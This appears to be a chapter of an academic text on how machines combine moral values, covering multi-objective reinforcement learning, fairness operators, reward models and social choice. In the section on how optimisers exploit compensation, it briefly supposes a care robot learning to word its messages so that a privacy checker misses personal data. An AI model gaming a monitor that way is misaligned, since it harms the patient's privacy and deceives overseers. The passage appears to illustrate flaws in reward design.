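Hypothetical retrospection lets a machine consider several moral theories without putting them on a common scale. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised it for decisions with uncertain outcomes, and Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned it into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. For each possible outcome of each action, the program checks whether the choice could still be defended in hindsight. For example, someone who gives up an apple for an even chance of a holiday in Hawaii can defend that choice as a good bet even after losing, but someone who took the apple has no such defence.

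In the program, an outcome of one action attacks an outcome of another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did the second outcome violate a moral principle that the first did not, or bring less utility?
2. Was the second action also the worse choice in prospect, with a higher probability of violating the principle or no higher expected utility?

An action's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that escape attack, and the machine picks the action with the highest acceptability.

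Kolker and colleagues apply this to a library system that can recommend a useful book to a student the night before a test. The system can identify the book only from other students' borrowing records. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 30 to 54 per cent. If passing the test is all that matters, the system recommends the book. When they add a rule against misusing personal data, every outcome of recommending the book comes under attack because each involves the misuse, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. Making no recommendation is open to attack only if the student fails, so it has an acceptability of 0.3 and the system chooses it. The published pseudocode instead cancels attacks when the two theories disagree, which would raise 0.3 to 1 but leave the choice unchanged.

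Large numbers can't produce fanaticism here, because an attack depends on which outcome is worse and not on how much worse. For the same reason, the procedure ignores the size of the stakes, as the median does. The system would still stay silent if the book made success certain, or if the student's life depended on passing. The procedure also doesn't use credences, so a theory that almost nobody believes counts as much as one that almost everyone does. In the example with scores of +1 and −1,000, each option loses to the other on one theory, so the result is a tie. Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible theories may produce a solution with the worst of both.

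In return, the method gives reasons for its choices, which the students found lacking in the program of Takeshita and colleagues. The library system can explain that it withheld the book because recommending it was certain to misuse other students' data. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) extends the procedure from single choices to plans, using the example of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. It also lets the people involved rank the theories, with ties where they are unsure. A ranking can give one theory priority over another, but it can't express the belief that the first is only slightly more likely to be right.

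## Using an operator in an agent that learns from rewards

So far, the care robot has made one choice among three options whose scores its designers already knew. A robot that learns by reinforcement makes a long series of choices and learns their consequences by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number calculated with a formula that its designers wrote or fitted to data. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

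If the robot's actions affect several values, a single reward already combines them. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward formula instead returns a list of rewards, one for each value or person, and the designers combine them with an explicit operator. They must also decide at what point to apply it.

### Before or after averaging

Suppose a robot looks after two patients, Ann and Ben, for two days. Each day it can stay with Ann, for scores of (1, 0), stay with Ben, for (0, 1), or go back and forth, which wastes time and gives (0.4, 0.4). The designers want to use the minimum, and they can apply it at three points:

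- After averaging: find each patient's expected score over both days and take the lower one.
- In each outcome: for each way the two days could turn out, take the lower of the patients' two-day averages, then average over the outcomes.
- At each step: take the lower score each day, then average over days and outcomes.

| Policy | After averaging | In each outcome | At each step |
|---|---|---|---|
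| Toss a coin once and stay with the winner | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between the patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, so its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5). If the designers average before taking the minimum, the coin toss gets 0.5 and beats a sure (0.4, 0.4), which gets 0.4. If they take the minimum of each outcome before averaging, the coin toss gets 0 and the sure result wins. Similarly, alternating between the patients from one day to the next is best if they apply the operator to each two-day outcome, but going back and forth within each day is best if they apply it every day.

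With a weighted mean, the three columns would be identical, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) already distinguished the first two placements, with an example in which the operator multiplies two objectives.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, match each point at which the operator can be applied to a kind of problem. Applying it after averaging suits a process that runs many times, such as a server that edits thousands of videos a day, whose owner cares about average cost and speed. Applying it to each outcome suits a treatment that a patient goes through only once. Applying it at each step suits immediate harms, such as car impacts, where the risk of injury rises faster than the force and many light knocks do less harm than one violent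 crash.

Mertens and colleagues point out that one problem can involve several of these timescales. In their example, three workers of different skill share three tasks that involve a toxic substance. On the worst task, the most skilled worker takes in an average dose of 17.5 a day, and the others would take in 28 or 56. In their formulas, the danger rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. A rule based only on daily doses keeps the most skilled worker on that task, but after 30 days that worker has taken in a total of 525. They argue that a responsible employer has to watch the daily and monthly limits, as well as exposure over years, and that existing methods optimise for only one timescale at a time.

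### Fairness in prospects and fairness in results

The coin toss gives Ann and Ben equal prospects, but it always leaves one of them with nothing. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) judge fairness by results, so they apply the operator to each outcome. A policy that is unfair every time then doesn't count as fair just because it evens out on average.

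*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite position. It argues that designers must apply the operator to the expected totals, because the operator is non-linear and applying it to each outcome therefore can't guarantee fairness. The operator is the generalised Gini welfare function, which *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as an ordered weighted average.

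Non-linearity alone doesn't support that conclusion. For the minimum and other concave operators, Jensen's inequality states that the average of the results is never higher than the result for the averages:

E[A(x)] ≤ A(E[x])

So if the minimum score averages 0.4 across outcomes, each patient's expected score is at least 0.4. A good score for fairness in results therefore guarantees one at least as good for fairness in prospects, but the coin toss shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

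But prospects matter on their own when the good is indivisible. Suppose the robot has one dose of a medicine that both patients need. The minimum is 0 in every outcome, so a rule based only on outcomes gives the same score to tossing a coin and always giving the dose to Ann. Most people would think the coin fairer, and it does score higher on the minimum of the expected scores, with 0.5 compared with 0 for always choosing Ann. Designers who care about both kinds of fairness could average the two measures. The coin toss would then score 0.25, always choosing Ann would score 0, and a sure (0.4, 0.4), if possible, would score 0.4.

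Fairness in results is harder to compute because the best action depends on the past as well as the present situation. The robot's best choice on the second day depends on whom it stayed with on the first. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household and should remember whose favourite it bought last week. Standard learning algorithms look for policies that depend only on the present situation. Designers can add running totals to the description of the situation, but this greatly increases the number of situations to learn about.

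Fan and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy for the geometric mean of the outcomes, even when chance plays no part. They prove this by turning the task of dividing indivisible items among people, already known to be this hard, into a learning problem in which the agent hands out one item at each step. An efficient method does exist if the designers apply the geometric mean to expected totals instead. Fan and colleagues also propose a learning algorithm that keeps running totals and uses them to choose actions. In two simulated environments, it achieved a much higher expected geometric mean than the best weighted sum did.

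### A weight large enough to put ethics first

Many designers keep the weighted sum because standard algorithms can handle it. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show how to choose a weight that gives moral rewards priority over the agent's own task. They call this ethical embedding.

In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The task reward is 20 for being at the destination and −1 at every other step. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. Three policies are best for some weight on the ethical reward:

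| Policy | Expected task reward | Expected ethical reward | Best if the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The method has three steps:

1. Find every policy that is best for some positive weights.
2. Pick out the policy with the highest ethical reward and the runner-up.
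3. Solve for the weight at which these two tie. Any larger weight makes the most ethical policy the best one.

Here the two policies tie when 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, or w = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists in any finite environment that allows a fully ethical policy, one that never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as possible. This is consistent with the result that no weighted sum can reproduce strict priority over continuous scores, because a finite environment has only a finite number of policies to compare.

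The weight is specific to the environment. If the designers made every task reward ten times larger, the agent would need an ethical weight above 70, and with a weight of 8 it would go back to throwing the rubbish aside. The guarantee also requires a fully ethical policy, and none exists if every route carries some chance of hitting someone. In that case, an agent could break a norm once, for a penalty of 1, in order to perform two praiseworthy acts worth 2, because the ethical reward adds penalties and praise together. Increasing the ethical weight wouldn't prevent this, since it multiplies both.

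The priority may also be too strong. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues discuss supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. Yet their fully ethical policy has to perform as many praiseworthy acts as possible, however much worse the agent does its task as a result. A designer who thinks using the bin is admirable but optional would do better with a weight between 5.2 and 7.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several moral values ranked by priority. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that balances safety, comfort and reaching its destination. The behaviour the vehicle learns depends on how the values are ranked.

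### Conflicts that a single reward hides

Rémy Chaput objects in a thesis chapter, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, that a weighted average hides how an action does on each value, even when the weights are well chosen. If three actions have expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two values, each averages 0.5. An agent that learns only the average may pick one at random, without anyone finding out that there was a trade-off. Chaput calls such cases collisions and points out that the minimum has them too, since (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both give 0.2. A collision is harmless if the user is indifferent between the actions, but no one can tell that from the combined number.

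Chaput's agents therefore learn a separate estimate for each value. They manage energy use in a simulated electricity grid, where the values are environmental sustainability, affordability, well-being and inclusiveness. He first defined a dilemma as any situation in which no action is at least as good as all the others on every value. Every situation met this definition, partly because a tiny difference on one value can create a dilemma. For example, an action with estimates of 0.9 on all four values is slightly worse on the first value than an action with estimates of (0.900001, 0, 0, 0).

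He then asked the user to set a threshold for each value, as a percentage of the highest estimate an action could have. If some action meets every threshold, the agent chooses the acceptable action with the highest total. If none does, the situation is a dilemma, and the agent asks the user which action to take and in what range of circumstances to repeat that choice. For the care robot, floors of 0.6 on every value ruled out all three options, so under Chaput's method the robot would ask the patient.

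Chaput tested the method with himself as the only user. Over 10,000 steps the agent asked 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. He set his thresholds so high that every step counted as a dilemma, and lower ones would have led to fewer questions. An earlier attempt to group similar situations automatically had produced 1,826 groups, and each would have needed an answer. The program also removed near-duplicate actions, which cut the number on offer from 8–25 to 2–6.

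The small number of questions is encouraging, but it depends on how widely the user applies each answer. One early answer covered about 800 later situations, and the test didn't check whether Chaput would have made the same choice in each of them. The definition also identifies dilemmas by low scores rather than by conflicts between values. A situation counts as a dilemma even when one action is the best on every value, if that action misses a threshold. When two actions meet every threshold but have opposite strengths, the agent adds up each action's estimates instead of asking the user. Chaput recommends setting the thresholds too high rather than too low, since an unnecessary question does less harm than an action the user didn't want.

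### Learning the value systems of groups

An agent that serves many people can't ask each of them about every conflict, but a program can learn their priorities in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for doing this for individuals. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) do it for groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people in a society largely agree on what each value means but weight the values differently.

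The program shows people pairs of action sequences and asks which sequence serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. It predicts the answers from the total rewards a and b of the two sequences:

P(first preferred) = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ)

It then repeats a cycle in which it assigns each person to the group whose weights best fit that person's answers, adjusts the rewards and the groups' weights, trains a policy for the groups, and asks about new sequences that the agent has produced. It asks about new sequences because rewards that fit the original ones may be wrong for behaviour that the agent discovers later.

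Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people in two environments. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against proximity, which here means trying to save lives at all costs, and 15 simulated people hold five value systems. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination, safety and comfort, and 28 simulated people hold 14 value systems. The table gives the average percentage of overall preferences, on comparisons held back from training, that each person's assigned value system reproduced in ten runs:

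| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grouping method, without new questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing multi-objective method, without learned groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new questions clearly help in the car environment, but the new method's advantage over the existing multi-objective method is small there. The new method found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true number, but only four to six groups for the car. About 47 per cent of the firefighter groups' policies were among the best possible trade-offs, compared with 41 per cent for the existing method, and most of the others came close.

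These tests favour the model because the simulated people's preferences were themselves weighted sums. They show that the program can recover such preferences, but not that real people have them. If a group preferred a balanced policy that no weighted sum ranks first, the program couldn't represent that preference. The program also needs many answers. Each simulated person in the firefighter environment had compared 100 pairs on each of the two values and overall, a total of 300 judgements, before any new questions were asked. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to reduce the number of questions and to study non-linear value systems.

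### Several reward models for one language model

Developers also train language models on comparisons. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. If they use separate reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, they need an operator to combine the scores. Suppose answer X gets 6 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, and answer Y gets 1.5 for each.

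| Operator | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1.5 |
| Product of the probabilities | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The sum favours X, whose helpfulness makes up for its poor safety. The minimum favours Y.

Developers can take the minimum over groups of people instead of over qualities. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts people into groups by their preferences and trains one model for all the groups, aiming to raise the expected reward of the worst-off group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite it as an alternative to training a separate policy for each group. Because MaxMin-RLHF applies the minimum after averaging over answers, it provides fairness in prospects. With two groups, a model could please one on half of the questions and the other on the rest, and still score well.

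The last row of the table uses a transformation that works like a logical "and". It converts each reward r into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ)

If σ(r) is the probability that an answer is good enough in one respect, multiplying these probabilities applies the product t-norm to rewards. In training, developers can instead add the logarithms of these probabilities, which ranks any two answers in the same order as the product. Increasing X's helpfulness from 6 to 600 would add less than 0.003 to this sum, but lowering its safety further could reduce the sum without limit.

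The transformation requires a zero point, which comparisons between answers don't determine. Adding 5 to the safety reward of both answers leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, because the preference formula uses only differences between rewards. But it changes the products to about 0.95 for X and 0.82 for Y, so X ranks higher. Developers who want a logical "and" must therefore decide what level of safety counts as good enough.

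### How an optimiser exploits compensation

A compensatory operator used for a single choice can only favour an option already on the list. Training, by contrast, searches a vast number of policies for ones that raise the total, and it tends to raise whichever score is easiest to raise. Fan and colleagues describe a delivery company whose agent maximises the number of completed deliveries. The agent concentrates on areas where many customers live close together and neglects the rest. When the engineers increase the reward for the neglected areas, the agent starts to neglect others.

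The easiest way to raise a score may also have little to do with the value it is meant to measure. Suppose the care robot's designers measure respect for autonomy by adding 0.1 each time the robot asks the patient's permission, and privacy by subtracting 1 each time it sends out readings without consent. Under a plain sum, eleven pointless questions outweigh one breach of privacy. Limiting each reward to between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent this, because small rewards add up over time. The designers could cap the total for questions, or take the minimum of the totals for each value. With the minimum, one breach keeps the result at −1 however many questions the robot asks.

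The minimum has its own weakness when training can inflate the lowest score. Suppose Monitor's privacy score of 0.1 comes from a program that checks outgoing messages for personal data, and the robot learns to phrase its messages so that the program misses the data. If the measured privacy score rises to 1, Monitor's mean rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but its minimum rises from 0.1 to 0.8, which is its autonomy score. A robot that uses the minimum would then switch from reminding the patient to monitoring, although the nurse would receive the same intimate data as before.

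## Testing the chosen operator and justifying the choice

Designers should test an operator before a machine uses it, because a formula that looks reasonable can still produce choices that nobody would defend. Tests can expose a bad operator but can't prove that a good one is morally right. People disagree about whether anything could prove that, and about whether asking the public would help.

### Five tests

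The designers should run each test on the whole program, including the steps that turn facts into scores, because the fault is often in those steps and not in the operator.

1. **Dominance:** Compare options where one is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. The program fails if the worse option ever wins or ties for first place.
2. **Stability:** Vary the weights and scores within the range that people find plausible, and rescale the scores in every way that their scales permit. The program fails if the winner changes.
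3. **Poor options:** Add an option that nobody would choose. The program fails if the order of the others changes.
4. **Extreme cases:** Invent options with very high and very low scores that nearly everyone would rank the same way. The program fails if an unacceptable option wins.
5. **Explanation:** Write down how each criterion contributed to the result. The program fails if nobody can say which criteria decided it, or if the people affected have good grounds to reject the reason.

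### The mean and the minimum under test

The equal-weight mean passes the dominance test because raising any score raises the mean, but the minimum fails it. Suppose the care robot could also show its reminder on a private screen, which scores 0.9 for privacy and 0.55 for health and autonomy. The private screen is better for privacy than the ordinary reminder and no worse on the other criteria, but both options have a minimum of 0.55, so the robot might choose either. Leximin would correct this by ranking the private screen higher.

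The minimum is more stable than the mean. Monitor's lead under the mean is so small that moving 5 percentage points of weight from autonomy to privacy puts Call first, and errors of 0.02 in the scores can also put Call first. The minimum has no weights to vary, and it keeps Remind first unless some score is wrong by at least 0.125. If the scores are only ordinal grades, relabelling 0.55 as 0.7 keeps their order but gives Remind the highest mean. The minimum gives the same result under any such relabelling that treats the three values alike, but not under one that moves the zero for privacy alone.

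Both operators pass the third test if the scores have fixed reference levels. With min-max normalisation instead, the mean ranks Monitor first, Call second and Remind last. Adding an option that scores 0 on everything reverses this order, with Remind at 0.746, Call at 0.701 and Monitor at 0.694.

The mean and the minimum both handle extreme cases badly. Leaving a dying patient undisturbed might score 0 for health and 1 for autonomy and privacy. Its mean of 0.667 is higher than that of any option in the robot's table, so a robot that used the mean would choose it. The minimum avoids this mistake by giving the option 0. But in an emergency where every action destroys the patient's privacy, the minimum gives every action 0, whether the patient lives or dies. It also ranks an option that scores 0.56 on all three values above one that scores 0.55, 1 and 1.

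The results are easy to explain. Under the mean, Monitor's lead over Call is the sum of +0.167 for autonomy, −0.100 for privacy and −0.033 for health. Under the minimum, Remind wins because its worst feature is less bad than that of either alternative. A patient who cares mostly about privacy could still reject the explanation of Monitor's lead, which would be a reason to change the weights.

Designers who repair one failure need to run all the tests again. Requiring each option to score at least 0.2 on every value, then ranking the remaining options by their mean, stops the robot from abandoning the dying patient. The same requirement also excludes Monitor, so the robot calls the doctor. But Call leads Remind by only 0.017, and moving 3 percentage points of weight from health to autonomy reverses their order. The choice therefore depends on weights that nobody has measured so finely, and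 the robot should ask the patient when possible, but the narrow margin isn't a reason to discard the operator.

### Testing a published set of conditions

Designers can also look for an operator that meets a list of general conditions. Baum and Slavkovik propose four for any function that combines moral values, and consider each of them minimal and widely accepted:

- **Idempotence:** A single value, combined with nothing else, gives that value. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which covers any number of equal scores.
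- **Neutrality:** Adding a morally neutral value to the list changes nothing.
- **Positive responsiveness:** Adding a morally positive value raises the result.
- **Pareto:** Raising a value on the list never lowers the result. This is weaker than the dominance test, because it allows a better option to tie with a worse one.

Most of the operators discussed so far fail at least one condition. If 0 is neutral, including it alongside a single value of 0.8 lowers the mean to 0.4 and the minimum to 0.

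| Operator | Idempotence | Neutrality | Positive responsiveness | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum, scores from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum, any real numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uninorm P/(P + Q), scores strictly between 0 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Baum and Slavkovik define moral values as numbers in a closed range, such as 0 to 1. No function can meet all four conditions on such a scale, although they don't draw this conclusion. Idempotence requires a single value of 1 to give 1, and positive responsiveness then requires a second positive value to raise the result above the top of the scale. The designers can remove the limits and add up the values, or exclude the endpoints and use the uninorm, for which 0.5 is the neutral score.

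These conditions suit programs that collect a varying number of reasons for and against each option. In Baum and Slavkovik's example of the wartime photograph, one consideration is relevant to censoring it and three are relevant to leaving it up. Averaging can lower an option's score when it gains a reason in its favour. For example, adding a reason scored 0.6 to one scored 0.8 lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.7. A sum avoids this, but it counts a reason twice if the designers list it twice.

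The conditions matter much less for the care robot, which scores every option on the same three values. Nobody adds a fourth value for only one option, so it doesn't matter how a longer list would change the mean.

### What agreement with people shows

Designers can also compare a program's choices with people's, as Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *ValuePilot*. Their program is meant for household decisions and combines six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. GPT-4 wrote the training data. After filtering, the data contained 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 possible actions, each scored from −1 to +1 on how far it served each value. A smaller network learned to score new actions. Forty people then rated the importance of the six values and ranked the actions in 11 scenarios, and the program predicted each person's rankings from that person's ratings.

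The program adjusts the scores to the person and the scenario, then compares the actions in pairs, using a version of PROMETHEE. If two actions have adjusted scores of r and s on a value, the first gets this much credit against the second:

credit = 1/(1 + e^−(r − s))

The program multiplies each credit by the person's weight for that value, adds up the results and, as usual in PROMETHEE, ranks the actions by their average net credit.

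| Method | Similarity to people's rankings | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot without personal weights | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The similarity figure is the average share of actions that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on, down to the whole list. Even a random order would average more than 50 per cent, so 73 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The personal weights clearly helped, which suggests that people's stated values help to predict their choices.

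The results are weaker evidence about which operator is best. Replacing PROMETHEE with the analytic hierarchy process gave a similarity of 72.9 per cent, which differs from PROMETHEE's result by less than the margin of error. TOPSIS gave 68.2 per cent and multi-attribute utility theory 67.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues also chose one setting, w = 0.3, because it matched human choices best, so the figures overstate the program's similarity to people if the same forty people supplied those choices. More than half of the participants were students. In an earlier version of the paper, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) caution that the generated scenarios may not reflect real ones and that other cultures may need different values.

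ValuePilot's rule also fails the poor-option test. Suppose a person gives two values a weight of 1 each, and two actions have adjusted scores of (0.7, 0) and (0.35, 0.345). The first action wins narrowly. If the designers add a third action with scores of (−0.2, −0.2), which is worse than the other two on each value, the second action wins by 0.266 to 0.262. This can happen because credit doesn't grow in exact proportion to the difference in scores.

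The setting w can cause a worse failure. It controls how much an action's score depends on how closely the strength of the action's effect on a value matches that value's importance to the person. This match ignores whether the effect is good or bad. That does little damage when w is 0.3, but Luo and colleagues suggest settings from 0.75 to 1 for decisions driven by personal preference. At 0.75, for someone who gives safety the highest importance, an action that completely violates safety scores about 0.5 before the scenario adjustment, while one that doesn't affect safety scores about 0. The program therefore fails the dominance test.

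Even perfect agreement with the participants wouldn't show that the program's choices were morally right. Luo and colleagues asked people what they would be inclined to do, not what they ought to do. A person who cares little about fairness will often choose unfairly, and a program that predicts those choices accurately will recommend unfair actions to that person. Asking for moral judgements would be more relevant, but majorities can be morally mistaken, as they were in societies where most people accepted slavery.

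Designers need human judgement because the test of extreme cases depends on it. But that test uses cases about which nearly everyone remains confident after reflection, so one clear failure on this test should count for more than a few percentage points of agreement about household habits.

### Whether combining views avoids moral choices

Designers who let society decide because they can't prove that their operator is right must still choose whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers must make these choices first, because society has no single combined ethical view for a machine to follow.

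These decisions can lead the care robot to any of the three options. The rankings of the nurse, the relative and the patient produced a three-way tie. If the designers exclude the relative, Call wins the Borda count. If they include everyone but ask for weights on the values and average those weights, the robot monitors. If they think only the patient should decide, the robot gives the reminder.

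Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's views still involves moral choices, but often moves them to a place where they are hard to see. They also point to a principle Amartya Sen called liberalism, under which some matters are for one individual to decide, whatever others want. For instance, a person who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block it, and other people's opinions seem irrelevant. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both such individual rights and unanimous preferences.

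The best reply is that moving a moral choice from the original question to the procedure can make it easier to settle. People who never agree about the value of privacy may still agree on a fair procedure, just as citizens accept elections that their party loses. A rule people adopt before they know whom it will favour is also easier to defend than weights an engineer picked. Baum and Slavkovik can accept this, since they want designers to justify the procedure and keep it open to revision, not abandon it. But the reply works only where the procedure is less controversial than the original question. A patient who thinks the relative should have no say, for example, disputes the procedure itself.

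### The case for social choice theory

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers who have to combine people's views should learn from social choice theory, the field that studies how to do it. They expect this to lead to fairer systems, more accurate answers to factual questions and wider public acceptance.

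Language model training is a good example of why developers need this advice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard way to fit a reward model to people's comparisons is closely related to the Borda count. In the ideal case, the data cover every pair of answers and the model can give each answer any reward. Training then adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn rival equals the average share of people who prefer it to a rival. That share is the answer's Borda score, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Developers who first reduce the comparisons to majority verdicts use Copeland's rule instead.

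The Borda count fails the poor-option test. Suppose 52 per cent of people prefer answer X to answer Y, and the developers add a clumsy paraphrase of Y that everyone likes slightly less than Y. X still gets 52 per cent against each rival, while Y gets 48 per cent against X and 100 per cent against the paraphrase. Y's average is 74 per cent, so it receives the higher reward. Conitzer and colleagues consider resistance to such near-copies important for chatbots, which often produce several versions of one answer.

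The choice of operator can also discourage people from exaggerating their ratings. If three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the mean is 5, and the first person can lower it to 4 by claiming a rating of 0. The median is 6 in both cases.

The main weakness of their case is that social choice theory identifies conflicts between desirable properties but doesn't determine which one to give up. The median resists exaggeration, but in Feffer and colleagues' model it gives a minority no victories. The promised accuracy also depends on what people know. If 101 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, it is right only about 2 per cent of the time. A society with a shared prejudice may be in the second position on a moral question. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values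 to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that people could manipulate society's values to bias the machines that follow those values.

Conitzer and colleagues can answer that developers already combine people's views, and that a rule developers have examined is better than one they use without noticing. This strongly supports using the theory to find faults in a rule, but it doesn't show that a rule without those faults gives morally right results.

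### Taurek's doubt about adding up claims

A more basic objection is that we shouldn't add up different people's claims at all. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, argued that suffering doesn't add up across people, since many people's minor headaches never amount to a migraine that anyone experiences. He asked those who think five deaths are worse than one to say for whom they are worse. He would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, so that each had an equal chance of being saved. His objection applies to a vehicle that minimises the average risk to everyone on the road, but not to a care robot that weighs one patient's health against the same patient's privacy.

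One of Taurek's arguments concerns a choice between saving the life of a stranger, X, and the arm of another, Y. Taurek thought that Y would be permitted to save his own arm if the choice were his, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. He concluded that it can't be true that we ought to save X. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questions the second premise by asking whether we differ from Y in a relevant way. One obvious difference is that Y would be giving up his own arm. A robot choosing between the two has no arm at stake, so any permission to favour oneself wouldn't apply to it.

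Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that the view leads to inconsistent choices. For example, suppose a robot may choose freely between saving Ann and saving Ben, and also between saving Ann and saving both Ben and Carl. It could switch from a plan to save Ben and Carl to a plan to save Ann, and then to a plan to save Ben alone. Each switch is permitted, but Carl dies and nobody gains. A defender of Taurek could reply that the robot should toss the coin once and keep to the result, or never adopt a plan that is worse for someone, and better for nobody, than one it has given up.

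Equal chances can matter even if numbers do too. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that the value of tossing a coin may outweigh that of saving the greater number when the groups are nearly equal in size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. Tossing a coin seems more plausible in that case than in a choice between one person and a million.

Taurek's headaches are harder to dismiss, because a plain sum of harms allows enough headaches to outweigh a death. Designers could ignore any harm less than, say, a hundredth as bad as the worst harm at stake. But if they look for the worst harm across all the options, adding a poor option that kills someone could remove the headaches from the calculation and reverse the order of two other options. If they compare two options at a time, they can get a cycle in which it is better to prevent enough headaches than many broken arms, those broken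 arms than one death, and that death than any number of headaches.
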